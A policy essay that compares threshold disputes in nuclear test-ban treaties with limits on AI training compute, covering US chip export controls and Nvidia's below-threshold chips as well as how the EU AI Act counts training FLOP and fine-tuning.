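Negotiations over a FLOP limit on AI training would probably repeat the test-ban bargaining of 1994, when each nuclear power wanted a threshold just high enough to permit the work it could not yet do by other means. The most advanced country could therefore accept the lowest threshold. Similarly, a government whose laboratories get more capability from each operation could accept a tight limit, but its rivals would see that limit as a way to lock in its lead.

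AI agreements can also contain the kind of ambiguity found in the phrase "whatever the yield". Two governments could sincerely declare that they permit no training above some amount of compute, "without exception", while one counts reinforcement learning on a finished model as training and the other treats it as product maintenance. The nuclear record suggests that negotiators should ask each party early on to name the borderline activity and say publicly whether it counts, as Russian officials apparently did for hydronuclear experiments in 2000.

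Permitted work can look almost exactly like prohibited work at the same site. Permitted subcritical experiments and prohibited hydronuclear ones take place in similar underground chambers with similar equipment, just as the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. Under the test ban, an honest party can show that it is complying only by letting someone measure neutron output. A detector can do this while revealing little about a warhead's design, but no one has an equally simple way to measure AI training.

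The biggest difference is that nuclear chain reactions have a physical threshold. Below k = 1 a reaction dies out, and this is true everywhere and will not change. The treaty's drafters could have written that threshold into the text but chose not to. Training compute has no known point at which a model suddenly becomes dangerous, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a choice, as 500 tonnes would have been. The compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, whereas a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

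A state that cheats on the test ban with a few grams or kilograms of yield learns little, which is a large part of why the treaty has survived despite its vagueness. Work just below the line is worth far more in AI, because it includes fine-tuning and other cheap improvements after pretraining. A gap of the same relative size could therefore remove most of an AI agreement's value.

Violations that matter are also easier to hide in AI than in nuclear testing. An underground explosion of several kilotons produces seismic waves that no government can stop and that foreign seismometers detect within minutes. A large training run also leaves evidence, but it emits no comparable signal showing what the chips are doing.

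The last difference is what the parties give up. The five powers had data from more than two thousand explosions when they agreed to stop testing, and they kept their weapons. Under a limit on AI training, governments would forgo systems that do not exist yet and that each fears another may build first. They would have stronger reasons to exploit an unclear line than Russia had to conduct hydronuclear experiments.

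## The 150-kiloton limit and the dispute over measuring it

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was clear, but there was disagreement over how to calculate a test's yield from the seismic waves it produced. In the 1980s the American government repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while a series of technical reviews found no basis for the charge.

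### How the leaders arrived at 150

Negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks. A Soviet recollection in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) describes a finished text on treaty paper, with a blank space for the threshold. Soviet weapons agencies wanted an allowance that grew as yields fell, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. According to van der Vink and Paine in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary had insisted on it overnight.

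Foreign seismometers could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with their weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because big explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site where it could test at megaton yields.

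The limit did not apply until April 1976, which gave the two governments time to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, such as those used for excavation. The companion treaty was meant to keep either side from disguising a weapon test as a peaceful explosion. Meanwhile, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data for the next generation of missiles. A similar delay in an AI agreement would encourage a last round of very large training runs before the limit took effect.

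### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure P waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The magnitude is

m = log10(A/T) + C

where A is the size of the ground motion in nanometres, T is the time one wave takes to pass in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They average this over many stations, then convert the result to kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

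American scientists based their formula on their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, because they knew the yields. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. Under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is old, cold and solid, and the waves lose less energy, so the same bomb makes a larger tremor there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

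Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published formula for each site, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

(The 0.75 is a gentler slope than the one used above for the much smaller event at Lop Nur.) For a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, log10(Y) is 2.176, so

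m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets

log10(Y) = (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.669, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

A legal test appears to be more than three times the limit. The same error would make a Soviet test of 44 kilotons appear to reach 150.

Subtracting a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before converting it to a yield removes the error. With these formulas, the right correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40. The example shows the size of the problem but does not reproduce the official calculation, because the American government's coefficients were secret and the Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992.

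Measurements also scatter at random. In the 1970s American officials described their estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent methods reduces this random error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. But averaging does not remove a bias that enlarges every P-wave reading from the same site.

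### "Likely" violations

As soon as the limit took effect in April 1976, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed a correction for bias. But the panel recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. In the worked example, applying half the correction makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like a 265-kiloton one. The smaller correction made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to make a false accusation.

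The accusations became public and official in January 1984, when a report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) said that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit. Reagan repeated the charge three years later in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987), warning that testing above 150 kilotons would let the Soviet Union develop more powerful weapons than the United States could under the treaty.

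Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put a test of 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kilotons and called it a violation. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues later calculated 150 kilotons for the same test. The 467 kilotons in the worked example is near the middle of the magazine's range, as one would expect if the estimate had left out the bias correction.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the correction used. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Neither result shows cheating, because about half of the tests conducted exactly at a limit will measure above it. Sykes and colleagues estimated that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged 152.7 kilotons. The average fell to 149.7 when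 they also used surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada.

The accusers also pointed to the pattern of testing. About two years after the limit took effect, the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger. If the Soviet Union had been testing at 150 kilotons before then, it must have been exceeding the limit afterwards. But nobody had shown that the earlier tests were at the limit. The Soviet Union might also have moved its largest permitted tests from the Arctic to Semipalatinsk.

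Officials also misused the factor of two. Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, and called that a serious military matter. An error that large was possible, but a government planning a 300-kiloton test could not count on it. The chance that such a test would measure 150 or less is under one in 40, and the chance of two in a row is under one in 1,600 if the errors are independent. A year later William Burns, the head of the arms control agency, treated a weakness in American measurement as evidence of Soviet violations. He explained that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating."

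The main critics were not neutral or wholly independent of each other. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine's environmental group wanted testing to end. Stronger support for their view comes from statisticians at Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons and had no interest in clearing the Soviet Union. They concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reported a revised formula for Semipalatinsk that closely fitted yields Russia had announced in the early 1990s. These statistics cannot rule out one test at 160 or 170 kilotons, but they make a programme of 300-kiloton tests very unlikely.

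### The allowance for small mistakes

The negotiators foresaw that some tests would exceed the limit by accident, because a weapon designer can't predict the yield of a new device exactly. A test planned for 145 kilotons may release 155. In the spring of 1974 the Soviet side suggested an understanding about such mistakes, and the two governments settled its wording by 1976. Under the text given in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation but would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review every breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

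This allowance, which American officials nicknamed the "whoops" clause, let designers work close to 150 kilotons without risking a treaty crisis each time a test accidentally exceeded the limit. It also meant that either side could raise a single high reading with the other, but needed a pattern of them to allege a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment counted fewer than one high Soviet reading a year, so even if every one had been a real overshoot, their number alone would not have exceeded the allowance.

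The understanding did not prevent the dispute, because it dealt with errors in predicting a test's yield and the dispute was about errors in measuring that yield from abroad. It does not specify how far over 150 kilotons is still "slight", how a foreign government could tell that a breach was unintended, or whose estimate counts. If the American method put a test at 265 kilotons, the breach would not look slight to an American official, even if the actual yield was exactly 150.

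### Measuring at each other's test sites

The original treaty also contained a remedy for the bias. Its protocol required each side to supply geological data and the yields of two past or future tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The other side could then have fitted its formula for estimating yields to the rock in each area. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The exchange took place in June 1988. An earlier exchange might not have satisfied everybody either, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

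The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens, and engineers calculate the yield from that speed. The administration said the result would be accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismometers could be just as accurate once they were calibrated for the Soviet site. CORRTEX could also be inaccurate, because an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

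Van der Vink and Paine argue that CORRTEX appealed to some officials because it was useless against secret tests. It required a cable beside the bomb, which nobody could place without knowing the bomb's location, so it could not help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

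Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and proposed to settle the dispute by comparing their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) set out the plan for one test in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk in September, with scientists from each country taking measurements at the other's site.

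CORRTEX put the yield of the American test in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had given 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials said that the test was clearly below the limit. They were probably right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a true yield of 140 kilotons could easily measure 163. Seismologists had been asking them to make the same allowance for error when judging Soviet tests.

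In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. By June the two governments had agreed on a new protocol. It provided for CORRTEX-type measurement and seismic monitoring of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and for on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

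### Writing the measurement into the text

The 1974 treaty fixed the limit but let each government choose its own conversion formula. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake with training compute. Suppose an inspector knows only that a rival's site used 3,000 Nvidia A100 chips for a year to train one model. At full speed the chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 per cent of full speed, the total would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below a limit of 10^25, while at 40 per cent it would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the limit. An inspector who assumes that the rival's engineers are as efficient as those at home is making the same kind of assumption the Americans made with the Nevada formula.

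The text should therefore specify the formula and the source of each number in it. For the efficiency figure, both sides could observe a training run of known size and measure it with their own methods. They would need to do this before the limit takes effect, because leaving the calibration until ratification may delay it by fourteen years.

Drafters also have to specify what happens when a measurement lands slightly above the limit. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a treaty with a 150-kiloton limit could treat readings up to 195 as grounds for consultations and higher ones as violations. A test of exactly 150 would exceed 195 only about once in 40 times, but a country that carried out 200 tests at the limit could expect about five such readings, so the treaty needs a rule for patterns as well as for single results. This margin would also let a party aim for 170 and expect consultations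 at worst. To prevent this, drafters could set the legal limit at 115, so that a legal test would rarely measure above 150, but honest parties would have to give up tests that nobody considers dangerous.

The 1990 protocol suggests a less demanding safeguard: start measuring far below the limit. A test planned for 50 kilotons would break the treaty only if it released more than three times its planned yield, so an unmeasured test was unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. An AI agreement could similarly require developers to keep records and admit inspectors starting at a third or a quarter of the permitted compute.

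Nuclear negotiators also had a trusted measurement against which to check seismic estimates, because scientists with access to a test site can calculate the yield from radioactive debris to within about ten per cent. For training compute, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own logs, which an inspector would need to see and trust. For prediction loss, the measure that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, the parties would first have to agree on which text the models should predict.

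## Chips designed to fall just under export limits

Measuring a computer chip is much easier than measuring a foreign nuclear test. The manufacturer publishes the chip's speed, and any laboratory that owns one can check it. So when the United States limited the AI chips that companies could sell to China, there was little argument about which chips were over the limit. The limits were weak because they covered only some of the properties that make a chip useful for AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, repeatedly built chips for China that fell just below the limits, and the U.S. government took a year or more to respond.

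### The 2022 test

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, announced its first limits on AI chips. Companies needed a licence to sell chips above those limits to China, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The bureau wanted to keep China from using the chips for supercomputers and AI models that could help design weapons.

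A chip needed a licence only if it reached two figures at once. One was its processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

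The other figure was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and its threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. This speed matters because a large model is trained on many chips that constantly exchange partial results, and a slow link leaves them idle.

A chip could escape the rule if either its processing performance or the speed of its link to other chips fell below the limit. Lower processing performance would have made a chip worse at almost everything, whereas a slower link hurt performance only when chips worked together. Nvidia therefore cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. It sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and the newer H100 for the Chinese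 market.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Licence needed in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold* | *4,800* | *600* | *only if the chip reaches both* |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | no |

The H800 had more than three times the threshold for processing performance and could still go to China without a licence. If a training job takes 100 hours on H100s, and the chips spend ten of those hours waiting for the link, the same job takes 112.5 hours on H800s, because their slower link makes the waiting 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate while data are moving.

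DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides the best evidence of what the H800 made possible. In its technical report on the V3 model, released in December 2024, DeepSeek said that the full training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. It reported test scores comparable to leading American models of the time. That total excludes earlier research and experiments, and nobody knows how much better DeepSeek would have done with H100s. But the H800's slower link did not prevent the company from training a strong model.

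### The 2023 revision

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision, which took effect in November 2023, removed link speed from the test. Any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

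Companies had complained that there were several ways to count operations per second, so the bureau also defined "total processing performance" in the new rule and specified how to calculate it.

A limit on each chip's performance left another way round, which was to buy more chips, each of them smaller. The bureau answered with a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

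A chip with a processing performance of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If an H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, were cut into four equal chips, each would have a processing performance of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But each would have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at 19.4, far above 5.92. To bring it below 5.92, the manufacturer would have to spread each quarter over about 670 square millimetres. A buyer could still assemble the same computing power from such chips, but it would take more than three times as much silicon.

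Under the 2023 test, either measure alone could make a chip subject to export limits. An administration official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the result "a bright line restriction".

The bureau created another tier below that line. Exporters could sell chips in this tier to China if they notified the bureau, which had 25 days to object. A chip fell into the tier if its processing performance was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if the figures were at least 1,600 and 3.2. The bureau exempted chips with processing performance below 4,800 that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres.

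### The H20 and the missing limit on memory

Nvidia announced the H20 in the same month that the revision took effect. Its reported speed was 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a processing performance of 2,368, just over one per cent below 2,400. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores on the same area of silicon, so its density fell to about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia did not even have to notify the bureau. Because link speed no longer counted, the H20 could also have the full 900 GB/s that Nvidia had reduced for the H800.

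| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Memory bandwidth, in the last row, is the reason Chinese companies wanted a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. It is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the 2023 test did not count it. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. An H20 can therefore write up to about 57 tokens a second for one user (4,000 ÷ 70), while an H100 can write about 48. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the H20 performs about 8 trillion operations a second, which is about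 five per cent of what it can do. Having much less computing power than the H100 therefore does not slow it down on this task.

The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of memory for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H20 is much weaker for training. Matching the raw computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. However, the H20 has become more useful to developers than it looked in 2023, because reinforcement learning has grown more important and requires a model to generate a great deal of text during training.

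### From limits to licences

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, but did not publish a new threshold. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, so the government was now restricting chips based on the property missing from the 2023 test. The next month, according to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia said it would develop another chip for China, the B30, with a type of memory that the controls did not cover.

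The US then reversed its policy. In August 2025 the bureau approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Later that year, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20.

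The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now judges applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that these limits roughly match two existing products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X's processing performance at 20,800, about one per cent under the limit. The bureau had chosen a limit that the chip could meet, rather than AMD trimming the chip to fit the rule.

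The rule's other conditions make versions made specially for China much harder to sell. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American shipments, so it cannot qualify. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. As a result, a weak chip made for China now has a harder route to a licence than the much stronger H200.

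The licences led to few deliveries at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the bureau approved these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, in records marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to late October, but on 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that the Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By then, these restrictions were doing more than any American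 threshold to keep the chips out of China.

### Renting what one may not buy

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by having a foreign subsidiary buy them or by renting time on them in someone else's data centre.

The subsidiary route depended on confusion about which rules applied. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* says that for about a year afterwards, a Chinese AI company could in principle buy the chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance issued on 31 May that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere needed a licence, and that this requirement was older than the abandoned rule. On that view, the loophole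 had never existed and companies had misread the law.

The bureau dealt with renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau defined "significant" as a combined processing performance above 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s. The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long, so a cluster just under it could supply the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about five months instead of two.

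To stop operators from dividing the chips among several sites, the rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work as a unified whole. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster published advice suggesting that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so may be ordinary compliance, or it may become a new way around the rule.

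The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media. The same chips can train a language model, so applying the exemption requires knowing what a customer does with them. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for companies headquartered in the United States.

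### How long each gap stayed open

Exporters could use the A800 and H800 to stay under the limits for about a year, and the H20 needed no license for about 17 months after it was announced. The gap for rented chips lasted longest. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers abroad. The bureau replied in 2023 that it was "also concerned" and was considering what to do, and it issued its rule three years later.

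Some of this delay is hard to avoid, since officials have to see a new product, learn what it can do and draft a limit that does not cover too many other products. Consulting with companies adds to the delay and can alert buyers to stock up. The bureau argued that even a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. Still, the bureau could change its own limits without asking anyone in China, whereas closing a gap in a treaty would usually require the consent of the party using it.

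### Evasion or compliance?

Nvidia's chips look like a way to defeat the rule. The bureau described the 2023 density limit as a way to "prevent technical workarounds". The Congressional Research Service says that Nvidia and AMD calibrated chips to fall just below the thresholds while still supporting AI development. A Chinese memory manufacturer also reportedly recalculated its chips' features to get below the October 2022 controls.

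Nvidia's defenders can answer that a company selling chips below a published limit is following the rule, just as a driver going 54 miles an hour is obeying a 55 mile-an-hour speed limit. The bureau said in 2023 that it wanted to focus on cutting-edge technology without unduly interfering with trade, and it deliberately left a tier of weaker chips that companies could sell after giving notice. The Chinese competition authority had also required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers as a condition of approving a merger in 2020, and in September 2025 it accused the company of breaking those terms.

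The H800 fits the first view better. It kept all of the H100's processing performance, and it let a Chinese company do the kind of training that the bureau was trying to prevent. But the drafters made this easy, because a rule requiring a licence for any chip above 4,800, whatever its link speed, would have covered the H800 from the start. A clause against avoidance might also have covered it, though companies would then have had to guess which weaker chips were acceptable.

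The H20 is closer to the kind of chip the 2023 rule encouraged. Nvidia cut processing performance by about 85 per cent, and the chip was much worse at training, which was the bureau's main concern. The rule also mentioned the danger of China deploying advanced models, but its thresholds measured only arithmetic performance, so Nvidia could sell a chip that was good at running such models. If the government thought that was dangerous, it needed to limit memory bandwidth in 2023. By January 2026 its rules included a memory limit, set high enough to allow exports of the H200.

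## How the European AI Act counts training compute and fine-tuning

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas American export rules measure what a chip can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then test the model, work to reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Developers may exceed the threshold, so staying below it only spares them extra work and scrutiny.

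The Act leaves much of the method for counting compute unspecified. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the details. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In May 2026, the July 2025 text was still the only version on the Commission's website.

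### Rebuttal and designation

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a chess program falls outside them however much compute went into its training. To identify general-purpose models, the Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the proposed and final versions. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the academic models among its examples were unrepresentative.

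The 10^25 threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it lacks such capabilities, but must send the argument to the Commission with its notification and bears the burden of proof. The main evidence is actual or forecast test results. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

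The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises as the leading models improve. Rebuttal should therefore become easier over time for the developer of a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, who can show how far the leading models have surpassed it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

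Designation is the Act's main protection against a strong model that took little compute to train. This protection weakens as the most advanced models improve, because a designated model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent to" theirs. Suppose a small model released in 2026 has an ability that worried regulators in 2024, but the leading models are far better by then. The Commission would probably have to base its case on the small model's impact, such as its large number of users, because its capabilities would no longer match the leaders'.

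### What goes into the total

According to a recital in the Act (an explanatory passage before the legal articles), total training compute includes any computation meant to make the model more capable before its release. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
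|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning | Testing the model, including simulated attacks |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training an existing model whose parameters the developer builds on | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
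| | Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn |

If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should count, although the Commission does not mention them.

The exception for public data lets a developer lower its total without changing the model. Suppose training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating a private dataset takes another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer publishes the dataset, the total falls to 8 × 10^24. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. That reason hardly applies to a company that generated the text itself, and the Commission could argue this in an individual case.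 In practice, having to give their data to competitors may deter companies more than that possibility does.

### Estimating the total and notifying the Commission

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed it achieves. Providers can also estimate compute as six operations per parameter per token. The Commission recommends this formula only for certain large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

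This restriction matters for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

All parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first result is six times the threshold, and the second is a third of it. The second is the better estimate because inactive parameters add no computation.

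The hardware method gives a third estimate. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which can each perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips ran at 50 per cent of that speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be 5.0 × 10^24 operations, about 50 per cent more than the estimate from active parameters. The two estimates would match if the chips ran at about 33 per cent of that speed.

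Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true total could be above the threshold. The margin does not entitle developers to pick the lowest defensible number, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 had made an honest estimate or had chosen a figure that kept it below the threshold.

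The Commission counts every operation equally, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total. The American export rules, by contrast, give more weight to operations on longer numbers.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that the model will reach it. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run begins. If that estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model, including after release. The notification must give the total to two significant figures, even though the number may be wrong by 30 per cent.

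### When another company modifies the model

All this applies to the company that made the model. If a different company fine-tunes it, the Commission normally treats that company as the "provider" of a new model, with a provider's duties, when the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

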